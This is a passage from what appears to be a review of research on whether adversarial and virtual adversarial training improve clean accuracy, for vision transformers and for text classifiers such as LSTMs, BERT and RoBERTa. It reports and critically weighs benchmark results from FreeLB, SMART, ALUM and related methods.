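| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.92% |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% |
| Adversarial pixel perturbations | 80.42% |
| Adversarial pyramid perturbations | 81.71% |

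Random pyramid noise added 0.14 points and the adversarial version added 1.79, a difference of about six standard deviations, so the direction of the noise clearly mattered here. On MNIST, by contrast, random perturbations had produced most of the gain from FGSM-style training.

The gain also depended on dropout. Adversarial training commonly uses no dropout for the adversarial images, but Herrmann and colleagues dropped the same units for the clean and adversarial versions of each image. Without dropout for the adversarial images, pyramid training reached only 79.43% accuracy, lower than the ordinary network.

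Pyramid training needs the same extra attack steps as AdvProp. Herrmann and colleagues answer the objection that the gain comes from extra computation by saying that longer ordinary training does not improve ViT-B/16, but they give no figures. The benefit was roughly half as large after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset, where pyramid training raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 84.42% to 85.35%.

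In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, with two levels of augmentation. The weak level was cropping and flipping, and the strong level added RandAugment and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also tested a method that takes less compute, which learns one pyramid pattern for the whole dataset from gradients that training computes anyway.

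| Training of ViT-S/16 | Hours | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Pyramid, one step | 36.5 | 73.52% | 79.46% |
| Pyramid, three steps | 61.8 | 74.68% | 80.19% |
| Pyramid, five steps | 88.9 | 74.18% | 80.10% |
| One pattern for all images | 26.6 | 74.57% | 80.28% |

Strong augmentation raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 7 points without taking any longer. When pyramid training was added to strong augmentation, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.4 points, and the best result was only 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline. Herrmann and colleagues had found a much larger gain on top of RandAugment, but with a larger network and a different training recipe. Chiang and colleagues changed several things at once from that setup, so their experiment doesn't show which change removed the gain.

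### Borrowing discrete inputs from text

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, started from reports that adversarial training does not harm clean accuracy in language models and can raise it. They suggested that this might be because text is discrete, so adversarial changes such as misspellings also appear in ordinary writing, whereas adversarial pixel noise hardly ever appears in real photographs. This explanation is doubtful because one of the two text studies they cite perturbs embeddings, and the perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any text.

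Their method represents an image as a grid of "visual words". A separate pretrained network, VQGAN, encodes each small region as a vector, replaces the vector with the nearest of 16,384 entries in a codebook, and reconstructs the image from those entries. Training proceeds in four stages:

1. Reconstruct the image with VQGAN.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the reconstruction.
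3. Add 0.1 times this gradient to the original image.
4. Pass the result through VQGAN again, and train the classifier on what comes out.

The gradient changes about 3.8% of the visual words, or roughly 30 of the 784 in a 224×224-pixel image. Training takes 3.5 times the usual computation.

Clean accuracy rose from 79.91% to 81.46% for ViT-B/16, and from 76.13% to 76.52% for ResNet-50. The rise for a much larger transformer, from 86.90% to 87.02%, is too small to count as evidence. Only the ResNet-50 has a full set of controls.

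| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 12.19% |
| VQGAN reconstructions, no attack | 76.38% | 23.94% |
| 3.8% of visual words replaced at random | 76.47% | 29.01% |
| 3.8% of visual words changed adversarially | 76.52% | 30.66% |

Choosing the substitutions adversarially rather than at random added 0.05 points of clean accuracy, or 25 images in 50,000. Training on reconstructed images with a few random substitutions produced nearly all of the small gain and most of the resistance to FGSM. Mao and colleagues did not report a version with random substitutions for ViT-B/16, where the gain was much larger, but they found that training it on reconstructions without any attack also gave high clean accuracy.

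Mao and colleagues also tested the earlier methods. AdvProp slightly lowered the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16, from 79.91% to 79.54%. Pyramid training without separate normalisation lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.7 points, whereas Herrmann and colleagues had gained 0.8 points with separate normalisation. The two teams' training recipes differed in other ways, but the contrast fits what Xie and colleagues had found for ResNets.

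### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work concerns networks trained to resist attack, which still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and finds a substantial loss. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, attribute part of the loss to features that are hard to learn under attack, and propose using ordinary training to help. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) restricts the perturbations so that they don't erase meaningful parts of the image. It reports higher clean accuracy, but the method is meant to reduce the usual loss, which is easier than beating a well-tuned ordinary network.

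There seems to be little recent evidence on whether adversarial images still raise clean accuracy in large vision models, and the favourable results above date from 2019 to 2023. For models that combine images and text, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions an early method with claimed record results on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. Vision-language models now train on far more data, and in the ImageNet-21K experiment the gain was smaller with more data.

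## Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016: perturbing word embeddings to classify film reviews

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) extended adversarial training from images to text, by their own account for the first time. On IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, their best version lowered the error on ordinary reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. That is 370 fewer errors on 25,000 test reviews, a drop of more than six standard deviations. Another team later found a similar gain. Random noise in place of adversarial perturbations produced about two fifths of the improvement.

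### Why a word has no small perturbation

The raw input to a text classifier is a sequence of one-hot vectors. Each vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word it represents and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of four words, "film" might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "movie" (0, 1, 0, 0). Replacing one word with another always changes two entries by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41, so "movie" is as far from "film" as "banana" is. A vector such as (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) is closer to "film", but it doesn't represent a word.

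Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings instead. Adversarial training had been claimed both to regularise a model and to defend it against attacks, but they proposed their method only as a regulariser. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

### Perturbing a two-word review

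Embeddings are learned, so a network could escape a perturbation of fixed size by making them very large. If training multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the next layer's weights by 100, the answers on clean text would stay the same, but the perturbation would have a hundredth of its former effect. (Maxout networks could escape perturbations of their hidden layers in a similar way.) Miyato and colleagues blocked this solution by normalising each embedding v,

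v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v).

The mean E(v) and variance Var(v) cover the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training examples.

Let s be the normalised embeddings of a review's words, joined into one long vector. The adversarial perturbation is

r = −ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ).

Here p(y | s; θ) is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and ‖g‖ is the Euclidean norm of the gradient. The minus sign makes the perturbation lower that probability. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this formula changes each coordinate in proportion to the gradient's component along it.

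Suppose the review is "great film", with the embeddings (1.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.3), so s = (1.2, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3). A simple classifier multiplies these numbers by the weights (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4) and adds the products, giving a score of 2.2 and a probability of 0.90 that the review is positive. The gradient points along the weights, whose norm is 2, so with ε = 0.5 the perturbation is −(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1).

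| | "great" | "film" | Score | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Perturbed | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The limit on the perturbation's size applies to the review as a whole, and the embedding of "great" changes twice as much as that of "film" because the classifier depends on it more. Training adds the loss on the perturbed review to the loss on the clean one, with equal weight. As in the image experiments, the parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed.

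### Perturbing a review without its label

The formula above needs the correct label, which most of the IMDB training reviews lack. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already solved this problem for images with virtual adversarial training, which penalises the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the network's output. The penalty is

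KL[p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r)].

The KL divergence between two lists of probabilities p and q is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the labels. It is zero when the lists are identical. For the two-word review, the probabilities change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.77 and 0.23, which gives a divergence of 0.058.

Finding the worst perturbation takes an extra step. The divergence is zero at r = 0 and can't be negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is also zero. The algorithm therefore starts slightly to one side:

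1. Add a very small random vector d to the embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at s + d.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as the perturbation r.
4. Update the weights to lower the divergence between the outputs at s and s + r.

When r is small, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sharply the divergence curves in each direction. The gradient at d is Hd, and multiplying by H stretches d most along the direction in which the output is most sensitive. Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 9 and 1, and the random starting direction d is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying gives (5.4, 0.8), or (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling to length 1, which lies almost entirely along the more sensitive direction. Repeating the multiplication (the power method) would bring it closer, but Miyato and colleagues found one step sufficient on their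 image benchmarks.

They also illustrated why unlabelled examples help, using 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the boundary between the two labels ran through clusters of points, where a small perturbation could change many predictions. Penalising those changes pushed the boundary out of the clusters, so points in the same cluster tended to get the same label.

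### The film-review experiment

The classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word and updates a vector that serves as its memory. Miyato and colleagues first pretrained it to predict the next word in the 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then trained it to classify reviews. The baseline used the same pretraining, along with dropout on the embeddings.

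Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used a validation set to tune the dropout rate separately for each method and to tune ε for the adversarial methods. They chose the settings shared by all methods, such as the number of training steps, by tuning the baseline, so these settings should not have favoured the adversarial methods.

| Training | Test error on IMDB | Errors on 25,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without normalised embeddings | 7.33% | 1,833 |
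| Baseline | 7.39% | 1,848 |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% | 1,800 |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% | 1,695 |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 1,553 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 1,478 |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% | 1,523 |

Two LSTMs reading in opposite directions did no better, with error rates of 5.91% for virtual adversarial training and 6.02% for virtual and ordinary adversarial training combined. The best earlier result, from a more complicated network, was 5.94%.

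Each adversarial method beat its noise control by about four standard deviations, a much clearer difference than on MNIST. In a review of average length, s has about 61,000 numbers, so a random perturbation shifts a linear score roughly 1/250 as much as an adversarial one of the same length. Noise still lowered the error by 0.61 points when it covered the unlabelled reviews too, and choosing the direction adversarially lowered it by another 0.87 points.

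Miyato and colleagues gave one figure per method for IMDB and did not report how results varied across random seeds. The best check on whether the gains were due to chance is a repetition by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, who wrote their own implementation for *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018). Their baseline was stronger, with an error rate of 7.05%, and virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate to 5.69%. Noise on all the reviews gave 6.44%, again 0.61 points better than the baseline.

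### How much comes from the unlabelled reviews?

Pretraining on unlabelled text had already improved the baseline a great deal. Dai and Le (2015) introduced this way of pretraining an LSTM classifier in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They reported an IMDB error of 13.50% without pretraining; with it, the error was 7.64% in their table but 8.98% in their text. On either figure, pretraining reduced the error by at least three times as much as virtual adversarial training later did.

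The unlabelled reviews mattered less after pretraining. Adversarial training, which used only the labelled reviews for its perturbations, cut test error by 1.18 percentage points, compared with 1.48 for virtual adversarial training. The difference is 75 errors, or 1.4 standard deviations.

That comparison changes the type of loss as well as the data. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, varied the two separately. They used a bidirectional LSTM that started from pretrained word embeddings but had no language-model pretraining. They also tried entropy minimisation, which rewards the network for giving confident answers, whatever the label. The table gives their errors on IMDB.

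| Added loss | Labelled reviews only | With unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43% | not applicable |
| Adversarial | 5.96% | not applicable |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.98% | 5.52% |
| Entropy minimisation | 6.46% | 5.78% |
| Virtual adversarial and entropy minimisation | not given | 4.47% |
| All three | 5.68% | 4.32% |

Applying virtual adversarial training to the labelled reviews lowered the error by 0.45 percentage points, and extending it to the unlabelled reviews lowered it by another 0.46. Each reduction is about two standard deviations. When the classifier was also trained with entropy minimisation on the unlabelled reviews, adding virtual adversarial training lowered the error by more, from 5.78% to 4.47%.

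These figures are somewhat inflated, because the unlabelled data included the texts of the test reviews. When Sachan and colleagues added more unlabelled reviews, accuracy stopped improving at about 25,000 and then fell sharply. They did not run a control with random noise. Training with all the losses took about 15 hours, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

The plain network of Sachan and colleagues also suggests that the 2016 baseline could have been stronger. With a larger vocabulary, careful preprocessing and gradients computed over whole reviews, ordinary training reached an error rate of 6.43% without language-model pretraining, compared with 7.39% for the baseline of Miyato and colleagues. Sachan and colleagues left out embedding normalisation because it had lowered accuracy in their initial tests.

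### Results on four other datasets

Miyato and colleagues tested the method on electronics reviews from Amazon (Elec), Reuters news articles sorted by topic (RCV1), one-sentence film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and Wikipedia pages in 14 categories (DBpedia). Sato and colleagues repeated the experiments on all four. The table gives test errors from both teams.

| Dataset and year | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both losses |
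|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elec, 2016 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| Elec, 2018 | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.66% | not given |
| RCV1, 2016 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| RCV1, 2018 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 11.80% | not given |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 2016 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 2018 | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.26% | not given |
| DBpedia, 2016 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not given |
| DBpedia, 2018 | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.91% | not given |

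The gain on Elec persisted, although the 2018 figures for the adversarial methods are slightly weaker. Sato and colleagues lacked the computing resources to pretrain a large language model for RCV1 and DBpedia, so their baselines on those datasets are weak, especially on RCV1.

In 2016, virtual adversarial training alone made the classifier worse on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on unlabelled reviews had outweighed the ordinary loss, because the dataset has few labelled sentences and they are very short. Each training step used 512 reviews for the virtual adversarial loss but only 64 for the ordinary one. Sato and colleagues instead found a large improvement. The difference may be because they used accuracy on held-out reviews to decide when to stop training, which Miyato and colleagues had not done. Much of it could also be due to chance, since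 the test set has only 1,066 sentences.

DBpedia has no additional unlabelled texts. The 2016 gain was 98 fewer errors on 70,000 texts, almost three standard deviations, but random perturbations produced about a third of that gain. In 2018 the gain was only 21 errors. With an error rate below 1%, there are few errors left for a regulariser to correct.

### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Pretraining on next-word prediction gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" can both describe a film, a plot or an actor, so their embeddings are close together even though the words suggest opposite labels. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". Training on random noise moved it only to sixth place, while adversarial training moved it to 19th and virtual adversarial training to 21st. Similarly, "good" fell from fourth to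 36th among the neighbours of "bad".

Miyato and colleagues took this as a sign that the embeddings had improved. If two words with opposite meanings have similar embeddings, a small perturbation can move one towards the other, and a network can resist it only by moving them apart or relying less on either. The baseline's cosine distance of 0.361 between "good" and "bad" corresponds to a Euclidean distance of very roughly 14 in normalised 256-dimensional embeddings. They found that ε = 5 worked well, and ε limits the total perturbation across the whole review. The perturbation was therefore probably too small to turn "good" into "bad" and make the training label false.

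Two words are weak evidence, though, and separating them may not require adversarial training. In the network of Sachan and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" before training on the reviews, and ordinary training was enough to remove it from that group.

### Perturbations that point towards real words

Sato and colleagues wanted perturbations that a person could interpret. At each position in the review, they restricted the perturbation to directions towards the ten words with the nearest embeddings, and used the gradient to set how far it moved along each one. The perturbed embedding still isn't a word, but a person can read the strongest direction as a proposed substitution.

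On IMDB, this restriction did not reduce accuracy. The error was 6.08% with adversarial training and 5.66% with virtual adversarial training, compared with 6.12% and 5.69% for the unrestricted versions. The noise control came much closer to the virtual adversarial result than before. When Sato and colleagues moved each word towards a randomly chosen neighbour, on labelled and unlabelled reviews, the error was 6.08%. This achieved 70% of the improvement from 7.05% to 5.66%, leaving a gap of 1.9 standard deviations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving words in plausible directions, even if they are not the directions that raise the loss most. With labelled reviews only, the random version had a higher error, 6.69%.

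Turning a readable perturbation into an actual word substitution can also change the correct label. In one positive review, moving "better" towards "worse" would raise the loss, but replacing the word completely could reverse the correct label. In another case, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the classifier's answer from negative to positive. This is a true adversarial example because the meaning stays the same. Sato and colleagues gave only examples of such texts and did not measure how often they fooled the trained classifiers.

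### Resistance to altered text

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) tested whether the 2016 method defends against attacks, which Miyato and colleagues had declined to claim. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose which characters of a text to change. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level news classifier and adapted the 2016 method to perturb the classifier's character embeddings.

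| Training of the news classifier | Clean error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Character changes chosen by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Perturbing embeddings gave some resistance, but the attack still succeeded on most texts. Training on altered text worked much better against this attack, which is unsurprising because the training used a simpler version of it. Error on the 7,600 unaltered test articles never differed from that of ordinary training by as much as two standard deviations, so this experiment is not good evidence of a gain in ordinary accuracy.

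### What replaced this setting

Better pretraining soon beat the 2016 result. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained three-layer LSTMs on 103 million words of Wikipedia before adapting them to the reviews. By averaging the predictions of two models, one reading forwards and one backwards, they reached an IMDB error of 4.6% without any adversarial loss. The forward model alone had an error of 5.2%, according to *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019). That is still more than three standard deviations better than the 2016 result of 5.91%.

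In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) kept the penalty on changes in the output but replaced the small perturbations with paraphrases, made by translating a review into French and back. They reported an IMDB error of 4.20% using only 20 labelled reviews and a large number of unlabelled ones.

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) found that replacing words at random worked at least as well as translation on IMDB and two other review datasets. Applying the penalty to the labelled texts alone achieved 20% to 48% of the gain available with unlabelled data in nearly all the paper's classification experiments. By then researchers had largely moved from LSTMs to pretrained transformers and begun perturbing those models' embeddings during fine-tuning.

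## Fine-tuning pretrained language models with perturbed embeddings

Perturbing embeddings still helped after researchers moved from LSTMs to large pretrained transformers, but it helped less as the models improved. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) raised the overall test score of BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, but raised that of the stronger RoBERTa-large only from 88.5 to 88.8. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested such methods on four pretrained models. Clean accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, never by clearly more than chance would produce, and the methods gave little protection against attack. There is also evidence that random noise works about as well as adversarial perturbations in these models.

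BERT and RoBERTa learn during pretraining to predict hidden words in text. They share a design, but RoBERTa's pretraining text was about ten times larger. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and RoBERTa-large has 356 million. Developers fine-tune a separate copy for each task in the GLUE benchmark. For example, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another in RTE and MNLI, whether two sentences mean the same in MRPC, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA.

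### Keeping the gradient from every attack step

FreeLB builds on PGD, the many-step attack from the image experiments. The backward pass in each attack step can also give the gradient with respect to the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD training discards these weight gradients and uses only the one for the finished perturbation. FreeLB (free large-batch training) keeps them all:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings of a batch of texts.
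2. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the embeddings.
3. Divide the weight gradient by the planned number of passes, K, and add it to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation a fixed distance along the embedding gradient, and shrink it if its Euclidean norm now exceeds ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network has made K passes.
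6. Update the weights once, using the running total.

In the earlier example, a linear classifier whose weights had a norm of 2 gave the two-word review "great film" a score of 2.2. Suppose each attack step has length 0.2 and the random start does not change the score. Each step then lowers the score by 0.4. For this classifier, the size of the weight gradient is roughly proportional to the probability of the wrong label.

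| Pass | Score | Loss | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

With the same three passes, PGD training would use only the last row to update the weights. FreeLB averages all three rows, which gives 0.15 instead of 0.20, so its update is smaller.

The first pass happens before any attack step, so its perturbation is random. Zhu and colleagues used two or three passes per update, depending on the task, so a half or a third of the averaged gradient came from random noise. They compared FreeLB with other adversarial methods but not with random noise alone.

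Dropout normally drops different units on each pass, so each attack step would target a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the same units throughout the K passes. On CoLA, FreeLB gained 3.6 points with this change and 1.7 without it.

### Penalising changes in the answer

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a penalty on how much a small perturbation changes the model's output. The penalty is the same as in virtual adversarial training, except that it adds the KL divergences in both directions. For "great film", the reverse divergence is 0.073, and adding it to the earlier 0.058 gives a penalty of 0.13. SMART takes one attack step per update.

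The second part of SMART penalises the model when its outputs on unperturbed text move too far from those produced by a running average of its earlier weights. Without this penalty, fine-tuning on a small dataset can overwrite much of what the model learned in pretraining.

The published perturbation budget is surprisingly small, allowing no coordinate to change by more than 0.00001. A text of 100 tokens has about 102,400 coordinates in RoBERTa-large, so the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation is at most 0.0032. FreeLB's budgets on the main GLUE tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.6, about 50 to 190 times as large. The KL penalty shrinks roughly with the square of a small perturbation, so it's hard to see how this one could regularise the model much.

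*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed ALUM, which keeps SMART's penalty on output changes but drops its second part. ALUM can also be used during pretraining, where penalising output changes has an advantage over using labels. The label is the hidden word, but other words often fit the gap equally well, and a label-based loss would push the model away from them. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty ten times as much weight in pretraining as in fine-tuning.

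### The scores on GLUE

The table gives scores for RoBERTa-large on GLUE's development sets, which have public labels. The scores are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B (a sentence-similarity task), whose scores are correlations multiplied by 100. FreeLB's scores are medians over five seeds, and ALUM's are averages over five runs. ALUM used perturbations only in pretraining, followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

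| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
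| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |

FreeLB and SMART make their largest gains on two of the small datasets, CoLA and RTE. FreeLB gained 0.3 or 0.4 points on the four large datasets. This pattern fits the view of adversarial training as a regulariser, since a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit 2,500 examples.

The smallest training sets also have small development sets, so their scores are the noisiest. When Zhu and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning on RTE, they got a median accuracy of 85.6%. Their percentages correspond to 278 sentence pairs, of which the ordinary model got 40 wrong and FreeLB 33, a difference of 7 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The gain on MRPC was three pairs out of 408. CoLA is better evidence because the gain there was well above the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for ordinary fine-tuning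 and 0.9 for FreeLB.

But even the CoLA gain nearly disappeared on the hidden test set, where the RoBERTa ensemble scored 67.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and an ensemble of seven models scored 68.0 with FreeLB. On RTE the scores were 88.2 and 88.7. Averaging several models already reduces overfitting, so FreeLB may have had less overfitting left to reduce. FreeLB's settings may also have fitted the development sets too closely, because Zhu and colleagues chose the budget, step size and number of steps separately for each task.

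Their result on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions outside GLUE, supports the second explanation. A single RoBERTa model trained with FreeLB scored 78.81% on the development set, compared with 77.56% for their own baseline. On the test set it scored 72.2%, compared with 72.1% for the published ordinary model.

BERT-base, the weaker model, gained more on the hidden test set, without any ensemble. Its score rose by 3.7 points on RTE, 2.4 on CoLA, 1.3 on QNLI and 1.1 on MNLI, but its accuracy on MRPC fell by 1.3. The baseline scores came from BERT's developers, so differences in fine-tuning could explain part of the change. ALBERT-xxlarge started ahead of RoBERTa-large on most tasks, and FreeLB also improved it, by an average of 0.6 points across the eight development sets, compared with 0.9 for RoBERTa-large.

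### What produced SMART's gains?

SMART's apparent gain of 5.4 points on RTE is the largest in the table, but much of the evidence suggests that the adversarial part contributed little to it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on BERT-base by removing one part of SMART at a time.

| Fine-tuning of BERT-base | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the adversarial penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
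| SMART without the penalty on moving away from earlier weights | 85.4% | 71.2% |

On RTE, removing the adversarial penalty lowered the score by 0.4 points, or about one sentence pair. Removing the other part did not lower it, so either one alone gave almost the whole 7.7-point gain. Perhaps both prevent the same kind of overfitting. The adversarial penalty seems to matter more on MNLI, where removing it erased most of the gain. That loss of 0.8 points is about 80 of roughly 9,800 development items, or 1.5 standard deviations.

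The RTE result also looks less impressive on the hidden test set, where a single RoBERTa model with SMART scored 87.9% and the ordinary RoBERTa ensemble scored 88.2%, though an ensemble has an advantage over a single model.

SMART probably did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC, although Jiang and colleagues reported a gain. They compared SMART's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a score for ordinary fine-tuning that they also listed as F1 (92.1 against 90.9). The 90.9 was probably an accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues reported scores from the same series as accuracies, and those scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 408. SMART's accuracy was 89.2%, 1.7 points below the baseline.

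### Does a smoother model classify better?

The usual explanation for these gains is that adversarial training makes the model's output change less when an example is slightly perturbed. Zhu and colleagues measured this by searching for the perturbation that raised the loss most, using 2,000 attack steps per text. The median rise in loss was lower with FreeLB than with ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets they examined. On CoLA, it was 0.00014 with FreeLB and 0.00061 with ordinary fine-tuning.

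Smoothness did not reliably predict accuracy, though. On MRPC, the FreeLB model in this test was smoother than the ordinary one but slightly less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 91.7%. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model's median loss rose about twenty times as much as the ordinary model's, yet its clean score was 0.9 points higher. Zhu and colleagues described the smoothness results as consistent with the accuracies, which seems to overstate how well they agree.

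### Perturbations during pretraining

Of the three experiments, the one by Liu and colleagues controlled best for extra computation. They pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps, using ALUM for the second half. An adversarial step needs two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass, so they also pretrained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. They then fine-tuned all the models in the ordinary way. The SQuAD task in the table consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and its F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

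| Pretraining of BERT-base | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 84.5% | 88.5 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 85.0% | 89.6 | 77.8 |
| ALUM in the second half, 1 million steps | 85.8% | 90.8 | 80.2 |

Longer ordinary pretraining gave between a third and a half of ALUM's improvement, so a comparison at equal steps can be quite misleading. The remaining gain is probably real. On MNLI's second development set, which uses texts from other sources, ALUM beat the longer-trained model by 1.3 points. Over both sets, with nearly 20,000 items, it made about 200 fewer errors, a difference of 2.7 standard deviations. That calculation does not account for variation between pretraining runs, each of which took ten days on 16 processors.

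The experiment also tested the models on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage. On its harder version, the F1 score was 54.0 for the ordinary model, 56.2 after longer pretraining and 60.4 with ALUM. The distracting sentences were the same for every model, so these scores are better evidence of accuracy on difficult text than of resistance to an attacker who adapts to the model.

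Liu and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps. Ordinary training raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. ALUM made about 60 fewer errors than ordinary training on the first development set, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations. Across the eight GLUE tasks in the earlier table, ALUM's largest gain over published RoBERTa-large was 0.7 points, QQP did not change, and STS-B fell by 0.3. Unlike the gains from FreeLB and SMART, ALUM's were not concentrated on small datasets.

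### Do better models gain less?

Wang and Lin compared PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, another method that perturbs token embeddings, with ordinary fine-tuning on complete test sets. Their results for SST2, which has 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, appear below with the number of errors in brackets. The models are the smaller "base" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and DeBERTa is the newest.

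| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% (154) | 93.79% (113) | 95.22% (87) |
| PGD | 92.64% (134) | 94.29% (104) | 94.67% (97) |
| FreeLB | 91.98% (146) | 95.11% (89) | 95.22% (87) |
| TAVAT | 92.64% (134) | 95.17% (88) | 95.83% (76) |

PGD raises clean accuracy by 1.1 points for BERT and 0.5 for RoBERTa, and lowers it by 0.55 for DeBERTa. This is weak evidence that the gain disappears as models improve, because the change is only 1.2 standard deviations for BERT and 0.7 for DeBERTa. The largest improvement in the table, TAVAT's on RoBERTa, is 1.8 standard deviations.

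Wang and Lin also tested a larger model, BGE-M3, and three more datasets: MR (more film reviews), MRPC and SciTail (whether one sentence follows from another). The next table averages the results over SST2 and these three datasets, with the models in order of ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.6% | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
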